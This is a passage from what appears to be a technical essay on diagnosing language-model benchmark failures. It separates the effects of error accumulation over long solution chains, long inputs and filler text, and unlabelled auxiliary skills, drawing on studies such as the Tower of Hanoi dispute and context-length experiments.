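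The rewordings must also change the suspected feature. If number theory items confuse a model because they use the notation $a \equiv b \pmod{n}$, retelling them from a chef's point of view will not help if the notation stays. A better variant would say that $a$ and $b$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. If the model fails as often on that version, the notation is probably not the cause, but another phrase in the items could be.

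## Failures that build up over a long chain of steps

Rewording an item doesn't change how many steps its solution takes, so a model that fails because solutions are long will keep failing in any wording. The simplest account treats a solution as a chain of $n$ steps. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single mistake spoils the answer, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{n}$$

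A model that is 99% accurate at each step completes a 100-step chain only 37% of the time. At 99.9% it completes the chain 90% of the time. To find the length at which success falls to one half, we set $p^n = 1/2$ and take logarithms:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets the model complete about ten times as many steps.

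Length alone can therefore create a weakness profile. Suppose algebra solutions take 10 steps and number theory solutions take 60, and a model gets 99% of the steps right in both. It will solve 90% of the algebra items and 55% of the number theory items, although it is equally reliable in both topics. Conversely, a solve rate $S$ on solutions of $n$ steps implies a step accuracy of $S^{1/n}$. If the model solved only 30% of the number theory items, its implied step accuracy there would be 98%. It would be making twice as many mistakes per step as in algebra, so length alone would not explain the gap.

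All three assumptions can fail. Models correct some of their mistakes, one mistake can lead to others, and some steps are much harder than the rest.

Self-correction makes chains more robust than the formula predicts. If a model catches half of its mistakes, a per-step accuracy of 99% effectively becomes 99.5%, and the half-success length doubles to 138 steps. Some uncaught mistakes are also harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined the reasoning behind 237 answers and found 24 cases with a correct final answer despite an error in the reasoning. In eight of them, the model repaired the error or made it on a path it was only exploring. Seven errors concerned side claims, seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer, and only two left the correct answer without a valid argument.

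### Supplying the plan and the knowledge

It is hard to make a task longer without changing anything else. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, built tasks that become more tedious without becoming more difficult, such as counting how often certain words occur in a paragraph. With six words to count, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded within five attempts on 95% of short paragraphs but only 35% of longer ones. A longer paragraph adds counting steps, but it also lengthens the input, which can cause failures by itself.

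In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ruled out more of the alternative explanations for failure. They gave the model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model did not have to plan or know any facts, so a failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

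Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its chains, which implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

Sinha and colleagues take the first turn as proof that the models can perform a single step perfectly. But the total starts at zero, so the first turn requires only a lookup. Later turns are harder because they also require adding to a total that may have three digits. The models did much better on lookup and addition when tested on each separately, so they have both skills.

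Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, which suggests that the longer input itself caused some of the loss. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a correct history. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

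Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. It explains how a chain gets worse after a mistake, but not the first mistake, because the history before it contains no errors. In the figure for Qwen3-32B, a chain counts as failed from its first mistake, so the drop by turn 15 must have another cause, such as the longer input or the larger totals.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each new turn without referring back to their previous answers.

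Reasoning also made much longer chains possible. In a second experiment, the model received many words at once and had to give their total in one answer. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, and with at least 80% accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. By the simple formula, GPT-5 makes about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. These rates are rough because a model can add the numbers in any order or grouping. All of these models have the concept of addition, yet on a benchmark of 500-number sums GPT-5 would score high and Gemini 2.5 Pro very low.

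### Chaining problems the model can already solve

Real mathematics problems have harder steps than a running total. *R-HORIZON* (2025) links existing problems into a chain. In one example, the first problem has the answer 809. The second is about a morning walk that takes 4 hours, but it states that number as "the first answer minus 805". The model has to solve the problems in order, and it gets credit only if every answer is right.

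Each problem also has its own solve rate, so we can calculate how often a model should complete the chain if joining the problems didn't make them harder. *R-HORIZON* does this by multiplying the solve rates of the problems in each chain. The last column of this table gives a rougher estimate, calculated by raising the model's average solve rate on single problems to the power of the chain's length.

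| Model | Problems from | Single problems | Chain length | Chains solved | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 24.6% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 29.2% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 69.2% | 72% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 93.6% | 8 | 11.8% | 59% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 93.6% | 16 | 0% | 35% |

In most rows, the models do far worse than the formula predicts. They can solve the problems one at a time, so a missing concept can't explain the extra failures. Chain length doesn't determine the size of the loss either. Qwen3-235B solved about the same share of single problems from both AIME years, yet its accuracy on chains was 38 points below the prediction for one year and 3 points below for the other. Each AIME result rests on 30 chains built from 28 problems, so a few problems that cause failures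 in several chains could account for much of the difference.

The models failed mainly by making mistakes within individual problems. They rarely miscalculated the number that links one problem to the next, but they often stopped before answering the last problems. They also spent more of their reasoning on the first problems than on later ones.

For R1-Qwen-7B, chains of dependent problems were harder than the same number of unrelated problems in a single prompt, though the model scored lower than expected on both. Wrong answers carried into later problems can't explain this gap, because under all-or-nothing scoring a chain has already failed at its first wrong answer. The links between problems must lower the score in some other way, perhaps because the model has to work with a placeholder instead of a number.

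Some models got the last problem right after getting an earlier one wrong, even though the earlier mistake should have given them the wrong number to work with. *R-HORIZON* suggests that these models had seen the original problems in training. If so, the single-problem scores may be too high, which would make the expected scores too high as well.

A training experiment gives the best evidence that handling a long chain is a separate ability. Training R1-Qwen-7B on single problems raised its score on single MATH-500 problems from 93.6% to 95.6% but lowered its score on chains of eight from 11.8% to 8.4%. Training it on chains of four left the single-problem score almost unchanged, at 94.6%, and raised the score on chains of eight to 50.6%.

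### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument over long chains concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They ran 25 attempts per puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as they added disks, then collapsed to almost zero. The collapse came at about the same size even when the prompt included a correct algorithm. They concluded that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalises to more complex problems.

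*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the test measured how much a model could write. A move takes about ten tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Malek and colleagues note that the reply began as a joke but that some of its criticisms are legitimate.

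The program test shows that a model can produce the right algorithm, but not that it can follow it for hundreds of moves. The model may be recalling the algorithm from memory, since the solution is well known and probably in its training data. The experiment with the algorithm in the prompt is consistent with this, because a model that already knows the procedure gains little from being told it. Both sides' results therefore indicate that the models have trouble with execution. The two sides disagree about whether reliable execution is part of reasoning, and so about what the test should measure.

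Output limits can't explain the original collapse. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before reaching nine disks, where the solutions are still far shorter than the limit. Shojaee and colleagues later revised their paper, dropping the puzzles with more than 12 disks and reporting where the first wrong move occurred. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, and with about ten disks it usually came within the first 100 moves.

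An early first mistake rules out a shortage of tokens, but it doesn't show that the reasoning collapsed. If half of all attempts have gone wrong by move 40 and the error rate is constant, the share that survives all 255 moves is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{255/40} \approx 0.012$$

A small, constant error rate per move would therefore also reduce accuracy to about 1%. However, a constant rate fits other results less well. It predicts that a model would solve the five-disk puzzle 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on it. The same model also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Its accuracy per move seems to depend on the puzzle's size as well as the number of moves it has made.

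Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling of tokens caused the mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 failed the eight-disk puzzle with sampling turned off, but with sampling on it solved the puzzle 18.2% of the time and collapsed only at nine disks. This is weak evidence about long chains in general, because the eight-disk puzzle is a single item and the model makes effectively one attempt at it without sampling.

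Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves per prompt. Each new prompt continued from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so having to write a long answer was not the only obstacle. But it had to get all 255 moves right to solve eight disks, so small errors could still build up. With ten trials per size, even ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

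A better way to test the effect of length is to keep the puzzle the same and vary the number of moves requested. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) does this with ten disks, asking for only the first $c$ moves and shuffling the disks' labels so that a memorised solution doesn't help. Accuracy collapsed as $c$ grew, along a curve that fits an accumulation of small random errors. The collapse can therefore be explained without a sudden failure of reasoning, though the fit doesn't rule out other explanations.

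If small errors are the problem, checking every move should solve it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) handles each move in a separate call to the model and takes a vote among several answers. This solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The result shows what a model can do inside a system that catches its errors, but not what it can do in a single answer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, still reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi once the required sequence becomes too long for the model. All the models in these experiments are at least a generation behind the best ones of late 2026.

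A second puzzle in the dispute, River Crossing, shows that length can be a misleading measure of difficulty. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues had included unsolvable versions, with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat that holds three, a much shorter puzzle with very few valid solutions.

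### When a few steps do most of the damage

The formula $p^n$ treats all steps as equally hard. If some are harder than others, the average accuracy per step can be very misleading. A chain of 100 steps with 99% accuracy on each succeeds 37% of the time, but a chain with 99 perfect steps and one that the model always gets wrong never succeeds, even though its average accuracy is the same.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found both patterns. Models were given the solution strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time, seeing only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap places in $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. Most steps in this puzzle had almost no errors, but at the larger sizes a few steps had error rates above 50%.

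This difference determines whether voting helps. Suppose the model keeps answering until one answer is $k$ votes ahead, and there is only one plausible wrong answer. The chance that the right answer wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With $p = 0.92$ and a lead of three votes, accuracy at a step rises to 99.93%. The chance of getting all 255 moves right then rises from almost zero to about 85%. Voting doesn't change accuracy at a step where $p = 0.5$, and it lowers accuracy to 23% where $p = 0.4$.

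The results for GPT-5.2 on Checkers Jumping show the effect of hard steps clearly.

| Checkers per colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The puzzles that GPT-5.2 failed with voting contain steps that it repeatedly gets wrong. It always solved the 224-move puzzle, never solved the 255-move one and nearly always solved the 288-move one. If length were the main cause of failure, success would fall steadily as the puzzles got longer.

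The hardest steps use the same rule as the others. Pushkin and Abbé examined the mistakes on some of them and found that o4-mini tended to drop a red checker from a long row of identical letters, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. The models usually chose the right move but copied the board incorrectly. Numbering the checkers might prevent this, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test it. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain why they were hard.

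On the 255-move puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier, so it does not lack the rule for that step. LEAD makes use of this effect. When the model's answers disagree, LEAD has it predict eight moves at a time from several recent positions and combines the predictions for the current move.

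### Why long answers and wrong answers go together

People often measure length by how much the model wrote, because that is easy to count. Wrong answers tend to be longer. *ShorterBetter* (2025) collected ten answers to each of 150 math problems from two small reasoning models and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. On the same problem, wrong answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

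Both sets of answers are to the same problems, so the gap can't arise because one set required longer solutions. More likely, the mistake causes the extra length, because a model that has made a mistake goes on to try other approaches and check its work.

In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this. They sampled 128 answers per problem from two small models and again found that longer answers were less accurate, even within a single problem. They read the answers and found that the long ones usually followed an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong approach. They then cut wrong answers off at various points and had the model continue from there. For most wrong answers, keeping only the first 20% made success much less likely than starting afresh, so the trouble had begun before the answer became long.

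Extra text can also make a model less accurate. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) took 240 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, deleted a failed approach from each, and let the model continue. Accuracy improved, which means that the text a mistake adds keeps influencing the model after it has moved on to another approach, and makes it harder to recover.

Confusing the length of the solution an item requires with the length of the model's answer can hide a real concept weakness. In an invented example, 100 number theory items all have ten-step solutions, and a model lacks a concept that 30 of them need. Without the concept, it writes 40 steps on each of those 30 and gets the answer wrong. It solves the other 70 in ten steps. Because only the long answers are wrong, an analysis that adjusts for answer length will attribute all 30 failures to length, although the missing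 concept caused them.

In the puzzles used by Shojaee and colleagues, models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed. A short answer may therefore come from an easy problem or from a model that stopped early on a hard one.

### Measuring length and finding the first mistake

The length of the reference solution avoids this problem, though it may still be a mediator. Counting steps is better than counting words, since one author may explain in a paragraph what another writes in a line. For the Tower of Hanoi, the number of steps is known exactly. For a competition problem, we can break several correct solutions into single operations and use the lowest count, or check that the conclusion holds whichever solution we count.

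Two slices with equally long solutions may still differ in where the model goes wrong. For each step $k$, we can calculate

$$h_k = \frac{\text{attempts whose first mistake is at step } k}{\text{attempts with no mistake before step } k}$$

If the simple formula is right, $h_k$ is the same at every step and equals $1-p$. If $h_k$ rises steadily, later steps are harder or the growing text makes mistakes more likely. Self-conditioning can't cause the rise, because $h_k$ is calculated only from attempts with no mistakes before step $k$. A spike at one step means that step is hard for the model.

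Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a 20-step number theory item and fails 33. If the first mistakes are spread evenly, with about 2% of the remaining attempts going wrong at each step, the failures look like slips that accumulate over the solution. If 30 of the 33 first go wrong at step six, where the solution needs the inverse of a number modulo 17, the length of the solution has little to do with the failures. A short item that asks only for the inverse would show whether the model can do that step in isolation.

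In puzzles, a program can check every move and find the first mistake. In ordinary mathematics, a person or another model has to read the solution to find it, which is harder when the solution is long. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the steps of AI agents. In the longest quarter of the records, the judges' accuracy at finding the first error fell more than their accuracy at judging individual steps.

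The written reasoning may also leave out what went wrong. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 wrong answers to counting tasks. In 434 of them, the final number could not be derived from the model's written reasoning. Sometimes the model described counting without doing any, and sometimes it confirmed a number that had appeared before the counting began. In such cases, the first visible mistake may be unrelated to the wrong answer.

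To find out whether the first mistake was a slip or the step is hard for the model, we can keep the solution up to the line before the mistake and have the model write the next step 50 times, as Pushkin and Abbé did for each position in their puzzles. If the model nearly always gets the step right, the original mistake was probably a slip. If it usually gets the step wrong, the step is hard for it, at least from that starting point. We can also correct the mistake and let the model continue. If it reaches the right answer far more often than before, the mistake contributed to the failure.

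These checks could help diagnose Llama 3.3's failures. One of its modular arithmetic problems, which involves $3x^2 + 2y^2$, requires a list of the squares modulo 23. If Llama sets up the list correctly but gets one entry wrong, the error is an arithmetic slip in a long calculation. If it repeatedly fails to use the fact that only certain remainders can be squares, that is much better evidence of a weakness in number theory.

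## Failures that come from long inputs

An item can have a long input and a short solution. A question about a 30-page contract may depend on one clause and take a single step of reasoning. A request to count the six-digit numbers whose digit sum is a multiple of 7 fits on one line but takes a long calculation. Errors that build up over many steps can explain failures on the counting problem, but not on the contract question. A slice may contain many long inputs because its topic comes with passages, tables or code, or because the evaluator asks its items late in a conversation, when the input includes all the earlier messages.

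Scores tend to fall as inputs grow. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of outputs, scored 93.5% on LongBench items of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on items of around 20,000. But the longer items also contain different questions, which may be harder for other reasons. To isolate the effect of length, researchers add text to the same question.

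### Filler between the facts and the question

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split each item into the facts needed to solve it and the question. They put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The items came from GSM8K, MMLU, the programming benchmark HumanEval and a very simple new task, in which the input lists the values of 50 variables and the model has to add three of them.

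The filler was essays, blank space or masked text. Attention gives each earlier token a weight when the model produces the next one. Masking sets the filler's weights to zero, so the model can't use the filler, but the question is still 30,000 positions after the facts.

In a separate run with the essay filler, the model had to copy out the facts and the question, and only a perfect copy counted as correct. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30,000 tokens of filler.

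| Task | Score without filler | Essays | Blank space | Masked | Perfect copies (essays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 96% | −85 points | −48 | −50 | 83% |
| GSM8K | 88% | −12 | −7 | −20 | 89% |
| MMLU | 63% | −24 | −20 | −21 | 97% |
| HumanEval | 57% | −48 | −32 | −50 | 89% |

The clearest case is MMLU, where Llama copied 97% of the items perfectly with or without filler, but its accuracy fell by 24 points when filler was added. Mistral 7B, the other small model, lost 8 to 34 points of accuracy with masked filler. Llama's accuracy still fell by 7 to 20 points when the blank space was moved in front of the facts, so that the question followed them directly.

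A model that passes the copying test can find the facts when told to copy them, but it may not have found them while solving the problem, because that was a separate run. In one example with 25,000 blank spaces, a model worked out that $x_2$ was 100 and then wrote that it could not calculate $x_2 + 46$ because it did not have the value of $x_2$.

Du and colleagues also had Mistral copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem from that copy alone. When the original input included about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Mistral therefore already had the ability to solve most of the additional problems it got right.

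Du and colleagues tested the larger commercial models of the time only with blank space, and these mostly lost much less accuracy. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost seven points on GSM8K and one on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained six on GSM8K. A Claude model fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of its answers were probably in a format the grader did not accept.

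### A control with visible filler

In the table above, masked filler did more harm than blank space on all four tasks. Length alone should not produce this difference, and neither should distraction, since the model can't attend to masked text. This suggests that masking itself causes problems.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, used a simple retrieval task to separate the effect of input length from the effect of visible filler. The input contains one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ends by asking for that code. Liu measured accuracy first with no filler, then with neutral text around the statement (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), and then with the same filler masked and every position unchanged. The masked and visible versions have the same length and the same distance between statement and question, so any difference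 in accuracy comes from masking.

With 32,000 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was visible and 48% to 54% when it was masked. Liu attributes the drop to masking leaving a gap of thousands of empty positions, which never occurred in the model's training. Masking also reproduced the original effect on MMLU, where two other models lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens.

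The masking result is therefore poor evidence that length alone hurts performance. Blank space has a similar problem. Long runs of blanks may also be unlike anything in the training data, so blank padding can lower scores without showing what ordinary text of the same length would do. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with blank space.

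The losses with essays, which are visible, ordinary text, still need explaining. Liu's main task needs only retrieval, and the MMLU test with visible filler stops at 4,096 tokens, so neither explains why Llama lost 24 points at 30,000 tokens. Length may make reasoning harder even when it doesn't impair retrieval, or the essays may have distracted the model.

Meaningless text in the input has little effect on newer models' average accuracy. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

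Individual questions changed much more. Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times with filler and 20 times without, then subtracted the change expected from chance. GPT-5.4 still lost an average of 26 points on the 10% of MMLU-Pro questions with the largest drops, while other questions became easier for it. The affected questions differed between models. Such changes would rarely lower a slice's score, but they can mislead someone who bases a diagnosis on a few failed items.

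### Text that competes with the facts

Real documents contain more than neutral filler. Liu also surrounded the statement with others in the same form, and accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens fell to between 11% and 21%. These results overstate the problem, because many of the added statements gave a different code for the same river and nothing marked the original as correct. Inputs of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 of these contradictory statements on average. In shorter inputs where no statement contradicted the original, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%.

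*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested models with real passages on similar subjects, leaving out any that contained the correct answer. Phi-2, a small model, answered 52.5% of questions exactly when it was given only the right passage, and 24.5% when it was also given 19 similar passages. Replacing 15 of the 19 with unrelated passages of the same length raised the score to 30.5%. Competition from similar passages therefore accounts for at least six of the 28 lost points. The other 22 could come from the extra length or from the four similar passages that remained.

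Four competitors may well be enough. A model's attention to the relevant text is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ is the score that the attention mechanism gives the relevant text and $s_j$ is the score of each other token. Because the scores are exponents, a few tokens that resemble the relevant text can outweigh thousands that do not. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured these scores in Llama 3.1 8B and found that a token in a competing passage drew about 340 times as much attention as a token of plain filler. If a tenth of the filler consists of competing passages, they take about 97% of the attention that goes to filler. Accuracy followed the same pattern, with a steep fall over the first tenth and little change after that.

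Input length still affected accuracy when the input contained competing passages. Gao and colleagues shortened inputs from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens by removing either competing passages or unrelated ones, and accuracy rose by about the same amount in both cases. Removing competing passages helped more than removing unrelated ones only when almost no competing passages were left.

### Shorter reasoning on the same problem

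A long input can also make a model reason less about a problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems alone and after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare. On 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 43% fewer reasoning tokens after the Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. For gpt-oss-120b, reasoning tokens fell by 51% and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs made almost no difference to these two models.

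An earlier question in the same conversation had a similar effect. The largest cut in reasoning, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered GPQA-Diamond science questions as the second question in a conversation. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, which means much of the reasoning it dropped was unnecessary. Kimi K2 Thinking's accuracy fell by eight points in the same test.

When the input contained filler, the models shortened their reasoning mostly by checking less. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after about 800 tokens without filler and 700 with it, but with filler it wrote 36% less after that point. To test whether the filler caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished solutions, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of filler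 in the input, compared with 21% when they removed the filler.

A long input can cause failures that look like ignorance of the concept by making a model skip its checks. Suppose a model first applies the wrong rule for modular inverses but normally catches the error when it checks the result. After a long passage, it skips the check and gives the wrong answer. Its solution is short and confident, with an error in number theory and no sign that the passage mattered. Rodionov and colleagues looked for signs of confusion in the reasoning and found only brief remarks dismissing the Shakespeare text as irrelevant.

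Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems, so if number theory items are harder than the rest of a benchmark, the same amount of extra text will lower their solve rate more. Reasoning length is a mediator, so adjusting for it would hide part of the harm from the long input.

In a second experiment, Rodionov and colleagues reversed some of these failures. They took the solutions that Gemma 4 31B had written after the Shakespeare and added a sentence telling the model to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare still in place and to 71.8% with it removed, close to the model's 72.7% on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, from 67.8% to 69.3%, so missing checks don't explain all of its losses.

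### Padding short items and trimming long ones

We can test whether long inputs explain a weak slice by lengthening its short items and shortening its long ones, without changing the question or the answer.

The padding should be visible, neutral text, since masked and blank filler themselves hurt performance. It should also be varied. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) used four kinds of padding, each in two positions, and found that English text especially hurt some models' performance on a Korean spelling test.

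Trimming is harder because it can easily remove something the item needs. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) used a benchmark that hides a few facts about people and objects in the text of books. Cutting the middle out of each input until a quarter remained reduced GPT-5.5's score from 92% to 31%, but fewer than 1% of the trimmed items still contained all the facts. When Arjmandi cut only the book text and left the facts in, the score was about 94%.

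*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) argues that models fail on long tasks because of the number of steps rather than the length of the input. Its evidence is that accuracy fell faster when the history was shortened. But the shortened history also lacked some of the model's own earlier work, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Trimming a long input must also remove enough text to show whether length caused the failure. On Arjmandi's questions that combine two facts, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 18 of 20 with no book text, 8 of 20 in inputs of 32,000 tokens, and 7 of 20 with the inputs trimmed to 8,000 tokens. Someone who saw only the last two results might conclude that the book text was harmless.

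Even a perfect trim removes both the length and the work of finding the relevant facts. We can separate these effects by padding the trimmed item with neutral text to its original length. In a hypothetical example, a slice on contract law has 40 items with short passages and 60 with long ones.

| Version | Short items solved | Long items solved |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 36 of 40 | 30 of 60 |
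| Padded with neutral text | 35 of 40 | |
| Trimmed to the necessary facts | | 48 of 60 |
| Trimmed, then refilled with neutral text | | 47 of 60 |

Trimming the passages to the relevant clauses raises the solve rate on the contract-law items from 66% to 84%. If the model solves 86% of items on other topics, all with short passages, trimming shrinks the gap from 20 points to two. The model can therefore apply contract law to most of these items once it has the relevant clauses. Neutral text of the same length barely lowers the solve rate, so the model probably struggles to find those clauses among similar ones.

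If the refilled items dropped back to 30 and the padded ones also fell sharply, length itself would be the likely cause. If padding hurt the short items but trimming didn't help the long ones, the model would be sensitive to length, but the long items would also be hard for some other reason. If neither padding nor trimming made a difference, we could look instead at the concept, the number of steps or an auxiliary skill.

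Each version needs repeated attempts, because with one attempt per item, a change from 36 to 35 correct out of 40 is compatible with a true fall of about 16 percentage points. Long items on other topics need the same treatment, as with rewording.

For reasoning models, recording the length of their reasoning also helps. If padding the input shortens the reasoning, and prompting the model to check its answer corrects the failed answers, skipped checks are a likely cause. For items asked late in a conversation, asking each one again in a new conversation serves the same purpose as trimming a long input.

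## Failures in a skill the label does not name

Most items require more than one skill, but a concept label usually names only one. Suppose an item gives a rectangle's perimeter as 34 and its diagonal as 13, and asks for the area. Geometry gives two equations for the sides, $x + y = 17$ and $x^2 + y^2 = 169$. Using them to find the area, 60, takes only algebra. A benchmark would probably label the item "geometry", so a model that writes both equations correctly but makes a mistake solving them loses a point in geometry. Fu and colleagues illustrate auxiliary skills with geometry that leads to a system of equations.

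Suppose a model gets the geometry right on 95% of such items and the algebra right on 70%. If the two are independent, its solve rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.70 = 0.665$$

The model scores 66.5% on the geometry slice, and a weakness profile would list geometry as a weakness. It fails 67 of the 200 items, 57 because of mistakes only in the algebra, seven only in the geometry and three in both. Eliminating the geometry mistakes would raise the score to just 70%, while eliminating the algebra mistakes would raise it to 95%. Whether the two kinds of mistake are independent matters little here, because with success rates of 70% in algebra and 95% in geometry, the score must lie between 65% and 70% however the mistakes overlap.

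The size of the drop depends on how many items in the slice need the second skill. If only half of them need algebra, the slice scores 81%, and we can find the cause by splitting it, since the model solves 95% of the items without algebra and 66.5% of those with it. If every item needs algebra, we can't split the slice this way. It scores 66.5%, and so would a model with 70% success at geometry and 95% at algebra. Adding "algebra" as a second label doesn't help, because both slices would contain the same items. A Q-matrix, a table that records which skills each item requires, would show the overlap, but we can only separate the two skills with items that need one without the other.

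Those items also have to be equally hard. Llama 3.3 did much better on the generated problems about linear equations than on those combining geometry and algebra. This does not rule out algebra as the cause, because the geometry problems may have led to harder equations.

### Setting up a problem and computing the answer

Word problems also combine two skills: working out which calculation to do, and doing it. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested these separately in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*. In one GSM8K problem, Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the answer is 10 dollars. They tested computation alone by asking for the value of $12 \times (50/60)$. They tested the set-up alone by giving the story and asking for the expression without its value. A second set-up test replaced the numbers with letters, so the right answer was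 $x \times (y/60)$.

Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When the models had to answer GSM8K problems immediately, they were better at writing the expression than at calculating its value. The researchers then let the models reason in writing. The average gains for the four models they compared, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, show that the original difficulty was mainly in the calculation.

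| Task | Gain from written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Solve the original problem | 62.8 points |
| Calculate a given expression | 58.7 |
| Write the expression, with numbers | 17.6 |
| Write the expression, with letters | 6.7 |

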